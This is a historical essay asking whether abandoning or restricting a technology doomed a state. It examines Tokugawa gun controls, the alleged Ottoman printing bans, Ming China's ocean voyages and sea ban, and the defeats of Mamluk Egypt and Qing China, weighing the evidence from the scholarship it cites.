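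Income per person in Britain more than doubled over the same two and a half centuries, while in China it fell. Japan therefore declined relative to Britain but not relative to China. Gun controls probably caused little of the gap with Britain. The limits on foreign trade and on building ocean-going ships are more likely causes, and Britain had advantages, such as cheap coal, that no change in Tokugawa policy would have brought Japan.

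Nobody conquered Japan or seriously tried to. The sea protected it, and the European powers in Asia were few and far from home. Later events suggested that Japan had been lucky. In 1808 the British frigate *Phaeton* entered Nagasaki under a Dutch flag, and its crew seized two Dutchmen and demanded supplies. The garrison was far too small to resist, so the crew got the supplies and left. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo with four American warships, and the following year the shogunate agreed to open two ports.

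Japan had stayed independent until then, and it remained so after the shock because it rearmed quickly. The Tokugawa regime fell in 1867 and 1868 to domains that had bought modern weapons, which counts as doom even though the country survived. The gun controls were only partly to blame. In 1853 the shogunate lacked steam warships and heavy coastal guns, and more muskets would not have made up for them. But its policy of keeping the lords weak had left the whole country poorly armed, and the shogunate could not afford to rearm it alone. It had to let the lords buy weapons, which some of them then used against it. The same controls had helped protect the Tokugawa from these lords for two and a half centuries, longer than most dynasties last.

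### The missing decrees

No one has found the decrees said to have banned printing in the Ottoman Empire. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II issued the first in 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death.

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, traces the story of the ban to a rumour in early modern Europe. Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians came to treat it as settled fact. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), quoted her conclusion that the surviving sources do not support a ban. She thinks the claim came from European scholars who already saw the Ottomans as inadequate and wanted to explain why they did not print.

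*The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev 2025) cites the French priest André Thevet as an early source for the two Ottoman printing bans. Thevet travelled in Ottoman lands in 1549, more than sixty years after the first supposed decree, which he dated to 1483 rather than 1485.

Bayezid could have issued a ban that is now lost, since few of the central government's registers survive from before the middle of the sixteenth century. But a ban on all printing is very unlikely, because Jewish printers opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, during his reign.

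A narrower rule against printing in Arabic letters, which Ottoman Turkish also used, is easier to believe. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned to print an Arabic text in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type in their lands. Sabev thinks such reports may have given rise to the story of a general ban. Yet in 1588, after local Muslims seized printed Arabic and Persian books from two European merchants, Sultan Murad III sided with the merchants and told his officials not to allow it again. A government with a strict rule against such books is unlikely to have protected the people who sold them.

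### What the Ottomans printed

The sultan's Jewish and Christian subjects had presses long before Turkish-speaking Muslims did. Jewish printers worked in Salonica, Cairo and several other cities. An Armenian, Abgar of Tokat, learned printing in Venice and printed six books in Istanbul between 1567 and 1569. A Greek monk, Nicodemus Metaxas, set up a press there in 1627, but soldiers destroyed it within months, after Jesuits persuaded the court that its books were hostile to Islam. Christians in Aleppo printed in Arabic type from 1706 to 1711. Sabev finds no sign that non-Muslims needed a licence to print for their own communities, though the authorities stepped in when one Christian church complained about another.

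The first Turkish press belonged to Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-speaking convert from Transylvania who served the Ottoman court. He was printing maps by 1719. In 1726 he asked the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, for permission to print books, enclosing sample pages of an Arabic–Turkish dictionary. The chief religious authority ruled that printing was useful, and in July 1727 Sultan Ahmed III licensed Müteferrika and a partner, Said Efendi. The licence covered subjects such as language, history and science. It excluded Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Qur'an, which copyists continued to produce by hand.

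Müteferrika published 16 works between 1729 and 1742. His successors reprinted the dictionary in the 1750s and published six more books between 1784 and 1794. That makes 23 editions before the state opened its own press in 1797. European printers produced nearly 30,000 editions in their first fifty years.

Sabev's *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)* estimates sales of Müteferrika's books from a list of his property at his death in 1747. Only one of the 500 dictionaries was left, but 249 of the 500 copies of a world geography remained. About seven in ten copies of the first 15 works appear to have sold, assuming the usual print run of 500 where the number is unknown. This is a fair result for a new kind of product, but it took up to 18 years.

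### Why so few books?

Since no decree has turned up, historians have looked for other reasons, the simplest being weak demand. Few people could read, and a large, skilled manuscript trade already served those who could. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a bookseller fail to sell a printed copy of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, although handwritten copies cost far more. The Medici press in Rome had printed the book in Arabic in 1593, and an eighteenth-century inventory listed 810 unsold copies in Florence. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* likewise presents Müteferrika's press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it.

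But Galland's bookseller was offering an unfamiliar foreign product. Printed Arabic books from Europe were often full of mistakes, and Muslims had good reason to distrust a Qur'an that Christians had typeset. We can't infer from the poor sales of these imports how a well-made local book would have sold in 1550.

Others blame the scribes. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who stayed in Istanbul in 1679 and 1680, wrote that the Turks had no law against printing but wanted to protect the livelihood of their many copyists. Giovanni Battista Donado, the Venetian envoy there from 1680 to 1684, rejected that explanation and thought the Turks feared that contact with Christians would profane their books. The 1727 licence fits Marsigli's account fairly well, because it left religious books to the copyists.

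Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, disputes the view that scribes and religious scholars opposed the press. Four religious scholars supervised the correction of Müteferrika's books, and scholars and calligraphers later worked for the state press, where their skills were essential. This shows that they could adapt once a press existed. However, most of Başaran's evidence comes from the nineteenth century, and earlier generations of calligraphers may have wanted presses closed even if their successors worked at a government press in the 1830s.

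*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), by Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin, makes the most ambitious argument. It starts from the idea that a ruler can collect taxes more cheaply from people who think he has a right to rule. In the Ottoman Empire, religious authorities did much to persuade people of that right. A new technology may give the ruler more to tax by making the economy richer, but it may also make taxes harder to collect by weakening the people who lend him legitimacy. The paper argues that he allows the technology only if he expects to gain more than he loses.

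This explains why the sultans treated guns and printing so differently. Guns made them stronger and did not threaten the religious scholars, so the Ottomans adopted them early. Printed books in Arabic letters, unlike those in Hebrew or Armenian, could have broken the scholars' hold on religious learning. By the eighteenth century, in this account, the sultans relied more on powerful families in the provinces and had less to lose from a press. The 1727 licence also fits this account, since it excluded exactly the subjects in which the scholars had most at stake. The first officially approved Ottoman printing of the Qur'an did not appear until 1874.

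The argument explains why sultans blocked printing, but there is very little evidence that they did. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should also have taken off after the 1727 licence, at least in the permitted subjects, but it did not. A defender of the argument can reply that the licence left out the most profitable books. Bibles, prayer books and other religious works were a large part of the trade in Europe, and the licence did not cover their Ottoman equivalent.

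Muslims in Iran, where Ottoman sultans had no authority, also took up printing late. Armenians were printing in Isfahan by the 1630s, but Muslims there did not print in Arabic type until 1817 or 1818, about ninety years after Müteferrika. Something the two societies shared must account for much of the delay, whether it was a strong manuscript tradition, low literacy, the difficulty of setting joined Arabic letters in metal, or religious authorities whom the ruler could not risk offending. A special Ottoman ban is therefore not needed to explain the delay, but the comparison does not show which of these shared causes was responsible.

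### Did late printing cause Ottoman decline?

Unlike the Tokugawa, who kept their guns, Ottoman Muslims went largely without printing for more than two centuries, whatever the reason, so it makes sense to ask what they lost as a result.

The best-known estimate of the benefits of early printing comes from Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), which compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at much the same rate before printing arrived, but between 1500 and 1600 the cities with early presses grew about 60 per cent faster. Printers might have picked promising cities, so Dittmar ran a second test based on distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had developed his press. The first printers guarded their methods and spread out from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press for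 reasons that had little to do with their prospects. The second test also found that early presses gave cities an advantage. Dittmar suggests that printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping helped merchants, and that cities with presses attracted skilled people.

If Ottoman cities could have had similar gains, they lost a lot of growth by adopting printing late. But a city can grow by drawing people away from its neighbours, so the gain to a whole country may be much smaller than the gain to its printing towns. Economists had looked for an effect of the press on national productivity or income and had not found a clear one. The gains also depended on merchants and artisans who could read and wanted to buy books. If Ottoman towns had fewer of them, a press in Bursa would have added less to growth than a press in Antwerp. Being close to Mainz may also have helped cities in other ways, although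 Dittmar found no sign of this before Gutenberg.

It is harder still to link the growth of cities to the fall of an empire. Selim I, who supposedly renewed the ban in 1515, conquered Syria and Egypt within the next two years. His son Suleiman took Belgrade and much of Hungary. An Ottoman army besieged Vienna in 1683, and the empire did not sign away most of Hungary until 1699. If the lack of a Turkish press was weakening the state, nearly two centuries passed before the damage showed in lost territory.

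Some Ottomans saw a connection between books and defeat. In 1732 Müteferrika published his own treatise on government, in which he urged the Ottomans to learn from how European armies organised and trained. Between 1792 and 1794 the state paid to print three military works translated from French, because it needed them to teach a new army. It is reasonable to guess that earlier and cheaper books might have spread such knowledge sooner, but the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion. Late printing probably held back Ottoman learning and trade to some degree, but nobody has shown that it caused the empire's decline, let alone its fall.

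### Using these cases in an argument

Japan did not give up guns entirely, but its government controlled their making and use for more than two centuries and kept its independence. Its lords were at peace during that time and no strong enemy was within reach, so its experience is little reassurance to a state with well-armed neighbours. Japan is also weak evidence against restraint, because the danger took over two hundred years to arrive, and the technology it then lacked was mostly the steamship and the heavy gun.

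The Ottoman case is weaker evidence than either side tends to assume. To use it against regulation, a critic would need to show that a government order stopped Muslims from printing books they wanted to print, and that those books would have changed the empire's fortunes. The licence of 1727 would be a better example than the decrees of 1485 and 1515, because its text survives. It shows that the government welcomed printing but still kept it out of what was probably its largest market.

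## Ming China's ocean fleet: did the ban cause the decline?

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, sent seven fleets to South-East Asia and across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. Zheng He, a Muslim eunuch in the emperor's service, commanded them. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) puts a typical fleet at more than 300 ships, some over 400 feet long, with about 28,000 people on board, whereas Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with three ships.

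In the popular version of what followed, the court stopped the voyages, destroyed the ships and forbade anyone to build more. Europeans took over the seas China had abandoned, and China stagnated until British gunboats arrived. The Independent's *500 years ago, China destroyed its world-dominating navy* blames an elite afraid of free trade. The website Human Progress uses the story to warn against pausing AI development.

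### Diamond and Landes

The geographer Jared Diamond wrote the best-known scholarly version of the story. In *Disunity is strength* (Prospect, 1997), he describes a power struggle at court between the eunuchs, who ran the fleets, and their opponents. When the opponents won, they stopped the voyages, dismantled the shipyards and forbade ocean-going shipping. Diamond thinks any state can make such a mistake, and compares it to the laws that held back electric lighting in London in the 1880s. But because China was a single state, one decision stopped the fleets everywhere, and with no shipyards left, nobody could reverse it. Columbus could take his plan from one European ruler to another until Spain agreed to pay. Once Spain grew rich from America, six other states followed.

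The economic historian David Landes puts less weight on court politics. In *Why Europe and the West?* (2006), he argues that China gave up westward exploration mainly because of its values and institutions. Officials saw maritime trade as a source of inequality and a temptation to leave the empire. The Ming tried to ban private overseas trade, which drove merchants into smuggling. Bribes and confiscations then raised the cost of doing business, and talented people went into other work. Landes also thinks the Chinese forgot much of what they had known about cannon and never learned to make modern ones.

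### Two policies

The Ming court banned private overseas trade in 1371, long before Zheng He first sailed, and ended the state voyages in the 1430s. The popular version merges these two policies, which began more than sixty years apart. The trade ban was in force throughout the voyages and remained law until 1567, when a new emperor let merchants sail abroad under licence, but not to Japan.

The ban helped the voyages by keeping private competitors out of the foreign trade that Zheng He's fleets later carried on for the emperor. Historians usually attribute the ban to piracy, diplomacy or a Confucian dislike of commerce. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, accepts that security and the new dynasty's authority mattered, but adds that the court wanted the profits of foreign trade for itself.

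The officials who ended the voyages had other reasons. The Yongle emperor, who launched them, was also paying for a new capital at Beijing, the restoration of the Grand Canal, a war in Vietnam and five campaigns against the Mongols. Siu (2023) argues in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* that the officials objected less to the total cost than to who paid it and who controlled the returns. The ministries paid for the voyages out of taxes, while the eunuchs locked the returning cargoes in treasuries that the ministries could not use without the emperor's permission.

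Siu disputes the common view that the voyages lost money, and estimates that the court made a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent on pepper. But the gross profit on this one product may not have covered the cost of the ships, the crews and the presents for foreign rulers, so the voyages as a whole may still have lost money.

The officials got their chance in 1435, when an eight-year-old boy took the throne. They dissolved the naval commands and had the sea-going ships broken up or rebuilt as boats unfit for the deep sea. The following year they set aside 15 per cent of the grain tax as the emperor's own income, to keep him from drawing on the public treasury. When he grew up he began sending missions overseas again, but in 1449 the Mongols captured him in battle, and from then on the northern frontier took priority. Like the American vote on the supersonic airliner in 1971, the end of the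 voyages was partly restraint and partly a spending cut.

### What the sea ban did

Chinese merchants kept going to sea despite the ban. Siu finds that private sailing grew after the voyages ended, because the court no longer had a monopoly to protect. From 1437 the court let people on part of the coast fish at sea again, and fishing was a good cover for trade. In 1449 a rebel fleet of more than 300 ships attacked the southern coast, and the court renewed the ban several times after that. But local officials and officers were involved in most of the smuggling cases on record. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean official shipwrecked in China in 1488, described merchants who constantly travelled abroad and sold foreign goods in public.

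Knowledge of the long routes survived too. A Chinese sailing manual that reached Oxford in 1639 gives compass bearings as far as the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

Serious enforcement of the ban began only in the 1550s. Until then, according to *The Golden Age of the Wakō*, traders who cooperated with the coastal patrols could keep trading. Wang Zhi was one of them. He lost his business when the patrols began to enforce the law, and he became one of the most powerful pirates on the coast.

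Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested whether strict enforcement caused piracy more generally. Because the ban covered the whole coast, leaving no coastal districts without it, they compared districts by how suitable they were for making silk, one of China's main exports. Districts with more silk to sell had more to lose from the ban, so if enforcing it caused piracy, attacks should have risen most there. In the strict years, from 1550 to 1567, the rise in attacks was 1.3 times greater in the districts better suited to silk.

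This is good evidence, because anything that raised piracy equally along the whole coast cannot explain the difference. It is weaker at ruling out causes that specifically affected the silk districts. New silver mines opened in Japan in the 1530s and 1540s, so Japanese buyers had more to spend on Chinese silk just before the crackdown. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, blames both the ban and a shortage of money in circulation at a time of high Japanese silver production. Piracy faded after the court relaxed the ban in 1567, as Kung and Ma's explanation predicts, but by then Ming generals had also spent years fighting the pirates.

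The sea ban did real damage by turning trade into piracy. Many of the pirates were Chinese merchants whom the law had made criminals, so their raids resulted from the ban and would have been much the same if Europe had never built an ocean-going ship. This hardly fits the belief that a state that gives up a technology is doomed because a rival state will overtake it.

### Did anyone want giant ships?

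Only the largest ships disappeared. Global Trade Magazine's *Why China Didn't Rule the Waves* (2016) argues that merchants had no use for them. A trader who sailed to India might have to wait months for the wind to change. It was cheaper to take a smaller ship to a port halfway there, sell silk and porcelain, buy Indian cotton and be home within the season. Timber also grew scarce. By the eighteenth century, the cost of building a boat on the central coast had risen about three times as fast as the price of rice. Chinese shippers were ordering vessels from yards in South-East Asia, often run by relatives or other emigrants.

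The timber prices come too late to explain a decision of the 1430s. Chinese merchants had also sailed large ships to India before the Ming came to power. The Moroccan traveller Ibn Battuta reported seeing thirteen of them at Calicut in the 1340s. So there had been a market for large ships on the India route, which the sea ban probably helped to end.

The argument is more convincing for the largest ships. Private trade boomed after it became legal in 1567, yet no merchant built anything like Zheng He's flagships. This isn't a perfect test, because the licences mostly covered ports in South-East Asia, but merchants who ignored the licences didn't build such ships either.

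The flagships may also have been smaller than people think. Blussé's *Oceanus Resartus; or, Is Chinese Maritime History Coming of Age?* (2017) criticises the historian of science Joseph Needham for accepting the traditional dimensions too readily. A wooden hull over 400 feet long would bend badly in heavy seas. The American schooner *Wyoming* of 1909, about 330 feet on deck, leaked so much that its crew needed steam pumps. If the Chinese ships were much shorter, China gave up less when it stopped building them.

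### The test of dates

If the end of the voyages or the sea ban ruined China, the damage should have followed within a reasonable time.

| Event | Years after the last voyage (1433) | Years after the ban was relaxed (1567) |
|---|---|---|
| Ming fleets defeat the Portuguese, 1521–22 | 88–89 | Ban still in force |
| China and Korea repel a Japanese invasion, 1592–98 | 159–165 | 25–31 |
| Fall of the Ming, 1644 | 211 | 77 |
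| Dutch surrender on Taiwan, 1662 | 229 | 95 |
| China's defeat by Britain, 1839–42 | 406–409 | 272–275 |

China had been without an ocean fleet for almost ninety years when it first fought a European navy. The China Project's *Battle of Tunmen* describes how Portuguese ships came to trade at Guangzhou in 1521 and refused an order to leave. The Ming drove them off and won again the next year. The Ming outnumbered the Portuguese and fought close to home, so these victories do not show that they could have won off the coast of India. But they do show that China still had enough of a navy to defend its own coast. The Portuguese settled at Macau in 1557 with Ming permission.

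Diamond's claim that no shipyards remained is also wrong. In the 1550s an official running the state shipyard at Nanjing compiled a manual of the vessels built there. According to the historian Kenneth Swope, a typical Fujian warship of the late sixteenth century carried a heavy cannon, a mortar and six long-range guns called culverins, more than any Japanese ship of the time.

The Dutch lost Taiwan to Zheng Chenggong (Koxinga), who was still fighting for the Ming after the dynasty lost Beijing. His father had made the family rich as a pirate and merchant, so the private seafaring that the court had tried to suppress produced the fleet that beat the Dutch. To defeat the Zheng family, the next dynasty, the Qing, imposed a much harsher ban. Schottenhammer, in *China's Rise and Retreat as a Maritime Power*, describes how in 1661 the Qing court forbade private voyages and moved the whole population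 of the south-eastern coast inland. In 1683 the Qing took Taiwan with some 300 warships, and then reopened trade.

The Ming dynasty fell to enemies who came by land. Chinese rebels took Beijing in April 1644, and the emperor hanged himself. Weeks later the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, came through the Great Wall and drove the rebels out. Treasure ships would have done little to stop either force.

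### What China may have lost

A better argument that the ban did harm is that it deprived China of practice at sea. Blussé agrees with Needham that Chinese navigation and ship design fell behind in the centuries after Zheng He's voyages, while European skills kept improving. He does not consider the voyages themselves a breakthrough in navigation, because the fleets mostly followed coastal routes that other sailors had long used. The later gap showed during Koxinga's siege on Taiwan, when a small Dutch ship sailed against the monsoon to Batavia (now Jakarta) to fetch help, which Koxinga had thought impossible at that time of year. A Chinese state that kept sending fleets across the Indian Ocean would have had a reason to study such ships much earlier.

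China also lost influence. Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, had been a base for Zheng He and paid tribute to the Ming. When the Portuguese conquered it in 1511, its sultan asked the emperor for help. The court told the Portuguese to give the city back but sent no fleet. A regular Ming presence might have deterred or reversed the attack, and Portugal would have found it much harder to enter the China trade. Schottenhammer dates the loss of China's naval strength to the mid-fifteenth century, decades before Malacca fell. She dates the wider retreat from the sea to the second half of the eighteenth century, when the Qing, after their victories in Central Asia, stopped expecting danger from that direction.

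The evidence on gunnery is weaker. Landes repeats a report that Chinese gunners fired balls of dried mud, but he takes much of what he says about Chinese guns from the historian Carlo Cipolla. Landes acknowledges that Cipolla had to rely on European sources such as missionaries and travellers. The serious lag that Andrade found in the Chinese record began about two centuries after the sea ban ended.

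The sea ban probably lost the Ming too little revenue to explain the dynasty's fall, even though its last emperors could not pay their armies. In 1594 the customs at Moon Harbour, the main port for licensed trade, collected about 29,000 taels (ounces) of silver. By 1620 the extra land tax for the war against the Manchus was raising about 5.2 million taels a year. Ten times the customs revenue would have covered less than 6 per cent of that. A state that had encouraged trade since 1371 would have had more to tax, but nobody knows how much more. Overseas trade also brought risks. Some historians link the crisis of the 1640s to a drop in silver imports, although others doubt that the drop was large.

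The longest-range argument concerns the industrial revolution. In *A Global Mission Refused?*, a review of books on the end of the voyages, Everdell notes that Kenneth Pomeranz gave the voyages little space in *The Great Divergence* (2000) but saw the withdrawal from overseas trade as pivotal. To explain Britain's lead, Pomeranz stresses accessible coal and the land and resources of the Americas. If he is right about the Americas, a China with colonies might have industrialised sooner. But Zheng He's fleets sailed to win recognition for the emperor and bring back valuable goods. Schottenhammer objects that people who ask why China did not colonise the world assume it had European goals. Colonies were also not enough to ensure early industrialisation, since Spain and Portugal had the first European empires in the Americas and industrialised late.

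If the officials had lost their argument in 1435, the Portuguese would probably have met a stronger rival in Asia, and China might have fallen less far behind Europe in seamanship. The men who scrapped the fleet can therefore reasonably be blamed for some relative decline at sea. Diamond is also right that no other Chinese ruler could pay for such voyages, because one government controlled the whole country. But later courts had more than three centuries to build an ocean navy before the British attacked, and they chose not to, so a decision made in the 1430s does not deserve much of the blame for China's lack of one.

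## Mamluk Egypt and Qing China: defeat by better-armed rivals

Mamluk Egypt and Qing China fit much better than Ming China or Tokugawa Japan with the belief that giving up a technology dooms a state. The Mamluks and the Qing had both used guns for generations when they lost wars to rivals with more or better ones. The Ottoman sultan Selim I ended the Mamluk sultanate. He beat its army in Syria in August 1516, took Cairo the following January and hanged the last sultan in April.

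### Ayalon's thesis

The Mamluks were slave soldiers. The rulers of Egypt bought them as boys, by this period mostly from the Caucasus, and trained them for years as mounted archers. They took power in 1250 and kept buying recruits because a mamluk's sons did not normally inherit his status. Their horsemen stopped the Mongols in 1260 and had driven the crusaders out of Syria by 1291.

In *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956), the historian David Ayalon argued that the Mamluks lost their state because of their pride as cavalrymen. They had cannon by the late 1360s, about sixty years before the first reliable report of Ottoman guns, and used them regularly in sieges. But a man with an early handgun had to fight on foot, which would have made a mamluk an ordinary infantryman. The army therefore gave handguns to black slaves, North Africans and the sons of mamluks, and never came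 to respect the weapon.

Some events strongly support this. In 1498 a young sultan let the chief of his black gunners wear clothes reserved for the elite and marry a Circassian woman. The mamluks killed the man and about fifty of his unit, and the sultan promised to sell the rest. Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan's 2022 study of Ottoman military intelligence, *Osmanlı Zaferlerinin İtici Unsuru Olarak Askeri İstihbaratın Önemi*, adds that an earlier corps of gunners broke up after religious scholars ruled against it and the soldiers resisted. It also reports that after the conquest an emir named Kurtbay accused Selim of fighting with an infidel weapon and dared him to fight on horseback.

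If Ayalon is right, all four steps hold for the Mamluks. In his account, the Mamluk elite limited the use of guns, the Ottomans adopted them in earnest, and the Ottomans destroyed the Mamluk state before it could catch up.

### Marj Dabiq and Raydaniyya

The armies first met on 24 August 1516 at Marj Dabiq, a plain north of Aleppo. The Mamluk sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, was about eighty. According to HistoryNet, he put the Damascus troops on his right and the Aleppo troops, under their governor Khayrbak, on his left. Selim chained his gun carts together across the centre so horsemen could not ride between them. His standing infantry, the Janissaries, stood behind the carts, and many of them carried handguns.

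In Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan's account, the Mamluk cavalry charged the Ottoman left, and about 150 guns fired together and broke up the charge. Al-Ghawri then sent his horsemen against the weaker Ottoman right. Meanwhile Janissaries marched on the Mamluk camp, firing as they went. Al-Ghawri called his cavalry back to save the camp, and the Ottoman gunners fired into them as they withdrew.

Robert Irwin (2004), in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Sultanate Reconsidered*, gives guns a smaller role in the defeat. At noon the Mamluks still seemed to be winning, but then Khayrbak led his men off the field, and al-Ghawri had a fit and died. Veterans resented having to charge while the sultan held back his newer recruits, and some horsemen stopped to loot. Selim also had the larger army, though estimates of the size of both armies vary wildly. Irwin thinks the Ottoman artillery caused more panic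 than damage, and that the chained carts were a bigger problem for the cavalry. But the carts were part of a method of fighting with guns that the Ottomans had learned from the Hungarians in the 1440s and the Mamluks had never practised.

The new sultan, Tuman Bay, had five months to copy it. He collected guns from all over Egypt, mounted more than a hundred on carts and recruited 200 Turkoman and North African gunners. At Raydaniyya, just north of Cairo, he dug ditches and hid his heavy guns in the sand, hoping to lure the Ottoman cavalry towards them.

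Selim learned of the plan from spies and prisoners. On 22 January 1517 some of his troops made feints in front of the guns while he led others round the Muqattam hills to attack from the side. Tuman Bay's guns were too heavy and too deep in the sand to turn round. He charged Selim's tent with his guards but killed the grand vizier, Sinan Pasha, instead. He then retreated to Cairo, which the Ottomans soon took. The Mamluks had plenty of artillery in this battle and lost partly because they relied on it too much.

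### Did the Mamluks reject guns?

Irwin argues that the sultans wanted guns but could not get enough of them. In 1471 a Mamluk general bombarded the town of Ayntab for nine days until it surrendered. The Mamluks also won the main battles of their 1485–1491 war with the Ottomans, and sent men with handguns on the last campaign of that war. Al-Ghawri cast cannon and bought more abroad. But in 1516 many of his gunners were away fighting the Portuguese around the Red Sea, and many of his cannon were in Alexandria and other ports to defend against an Ottoman fleet that never came.

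It also made military sense to keep the mamluks as mounted archers. A trained archer could shoot six arrows a minute from the saddle, while a matchlock could fire only one or two shots in that time. *Mounted Archery and Firearms*, an article in the journal *Vulcan*, points out that Ayalon never examined the technology of either weapon, although his thesis depends on comparing them. Giving the mamluks guns would have wasted years of archery training that the sultan had already paid for, when a peasant could learn to use a gun fairly quickly.

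Supplies were a harder problem. Egypt imported most of its copper from Europe, and the best sources of iron, saltpetre and wood for charcoal were in Ottoman Anatolia. From about 1507 the Ottomans sent the Mamluks war materials to use against the Portuguese. The Mamluks had little money to buy more. Al-Ghawri inherited a nearly bankrupt treasury in 1501, and *Memlûk Devleti’nin Sonu*, a Turkish university text, describes how he collected all taxes ten months in advance.

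Irwin also distrusts the sixteenth-century writer Ibn Zunbul, one of Ayalon's main sources, and regards him as closer to a novelist than a historian. The famous version of Kurtbay's challenge comes from Ibn Zunbul, so it is poor evidence of what mamluks thought.

Irwin argues convincingly that the Mamluks had no general hatred of guns. But the killings of 1498 suggest that the cavalry would accept gunners only as long as they remained lower in status. Ottoman cavalrymen disliked guns too. When a grand vizier gave some of them muskets in 1552, many promptly broke or lost them, and they complained that the powder dirtied their uniforms. But the Ottoman sultan had a separate infantry corps with high standing, while a Mamluk sultan depended on the horsemen who had put him on the throne. No Mamluk sultan banned guns, but the way the army was organised probably limited what they could do with them.

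Other states that fought the Ottomans in these years make the role of guns harder to judge. *War-Winning Weapons* (Agoston, 2013) compares the Mamluk defeats with the battles of Chaldiran (1514) and Mohács (1526). At Chaldiran the Safavids of Iran, who lagged in guns and also relied on cavalry, charged the same chained carts and lost. They gave up territory but retreated to the Iranian plateau, where Selim could not supply his army, and remained the Ottomans' main eastern rival for two centuries. Hungary had pioneered guns in the region and taught the Ottomans to fight from gun wagons. It had artillery at Mohács, yet the medieval kingdom did not survive the battle. Egypt had no plateau to retreat to, and the size of the Ottoman army would have endangered even a better-armed sultan.

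### The gap in 1839–42

The Qing faced a much wider technological gap. In 1839 their commissioner at Guangzhou, Lin Zexu, confiscated more than 20,000 chests of opium from British merchants and destroyed them. Britain sent a fleet the next year, and by August 1842 it had made the Qing open five ports, hand over Hong Kong Island and pay 21 million silver dollars.

| | Britain | Qing China |
|---|---|---|
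| Soldiers | About 4,000 in 1840; some 10,000 by 1842 | About 800,000 on paper, spread over the empire |
| Large warships | Up to 74 guns | Usually around ten guns |
| Armed steamers | Four in 1840; about ten in 1842 | None |
| Infantry weapons | Flintlock muskets, some with newer percussion locks | Matchlocks, bows, spears and swords |
| Deaths in battle | About 70 | Probably more than 3,000 |

Britain's advantage was clear from the first naval battle, in November 1839. Two British ships with a total of 46 guns fought 16 war junks and 13 fire boats near the mouth of the Pearl River. They destroyed four junks and had one sailor wounded. The iron steamer *Nemesis*, which arrived a year later, needed only about six feet of water. It could go up rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships into range of the forts.

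The Qing forts had hundreds of guns, but most sat on fixed mounts, so their crews could not follow a moving ship. Many of the guns used seventeenth-century European designs. British gunners also had better theory. In 1742 the English mathematician Benjamin Robins had described how to measure a cannonball's speed by firing it into a heavy pendulum, and found that air slowed fast shot far more than people had assumed. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Tonio Andrade argues that this kind of experimental science, as much as industry, gave Britain its advantage in gunnery.

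On land, the matchlock's burning cord made it slow to load and nearly useless in rain. Flintlocks could also fail in rain. In May 1841, villagers near Guangzhou surrounded a company of Indian soldiers whose muskets would not fire during a storm. Marines with percussion muskets, whose sealed caps worked in the rain, had to rescue the soldiers.

Poor drill made the Qing disadvantage worse. In an 1842 letter to a friend, Lin wrote that British guns outranged Chinese ones and kept firing while Chinese crews were still reloading. He asked the friend to keep the letter secret.

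The Qing army's size helped very little. The historian Mao Haijian estimates that troops from distant provinces needed about three months to reach the fighting, while British reinforcements could sail from India in a little over one. In July 1842 about 7,000 British and Indian troops attacked Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangzi. Fewer than 2,000 men held the walls. When the city fell, Britain could cut the main grain route to Beijing, and the court made peace.

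### Andrade's account of how China fell behind

In 1600, there was little reason to expect that better-armed rivals would one day defeat China. Andrade estimates that Ming armies in the 1400s had more gunners than England, France and Burgundy had soldiers of any kind. By 1560 the general Qi Jiguang was describing how musketeers could take turns shooting to keep up continuous fire, a method European armies adopted around 1600. The early Qing emperors were keen on guns too. In the 1670s and 1680s the Kangxi emperor had a Flemish Jesuit, Ferdinand Verbiest, cast several hundred cannon for his wars.

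In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol people of Central Asia and the dynasty's last serious rival on land. That victory began the long peace that Andrade blames for China's lag, while European states kept fighting one another from the Seven Years' War to Waterloo. Chinese soldiers came to drill for inspections instead of battle, and many took second jobs because their pay was low.

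The period was not very peaceful. In the 1760s the Qing failed to conquer Burma, whose troops had some better muskets than theirs, and the White Lotus rebellion of 1796 to 1804 cost the treasury more than a year's revenue. Andrade's explanation still holds if the kind of enemy mattered most. Rebels in the hills gave the Qing no reason to build better ships or siege guns, and the Burmese could embarrass the emperor but could not threaten Beijing. Still, the court failed to act on the warning from the Burmese war.

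### Policy and neglect

Some of the Qing backwardness was deliberate. The Manchu dynasty ruled a mostly Chinese population and worried more about armed subjects than about foreign fleets. In 1715 the Kangxi emperor refused to let a provincial general cast a light breech-loading cannon because he wanted to reserve the weapon for the banner armies, the hereditary forces that had conquered China. After a rebellion in 1774, the court tried to collect privately owned guns. Rules from the early 1700s also limited merchant ships to two masts and a width of about 18 feet, which gave shipbuilders little room to experiment.

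The court restricted knowledge as well. From 1757 it confined European sea trade to Guangzhou, and it discouraged people from teaching foreigners Chinese. In 1759 it executed a man for helping an English merchant write a petition. In the 1770s and 1780s its censors banned a large Ming encyclopedia of warfare, mainly because of what it said about the Manchus' ancestors.

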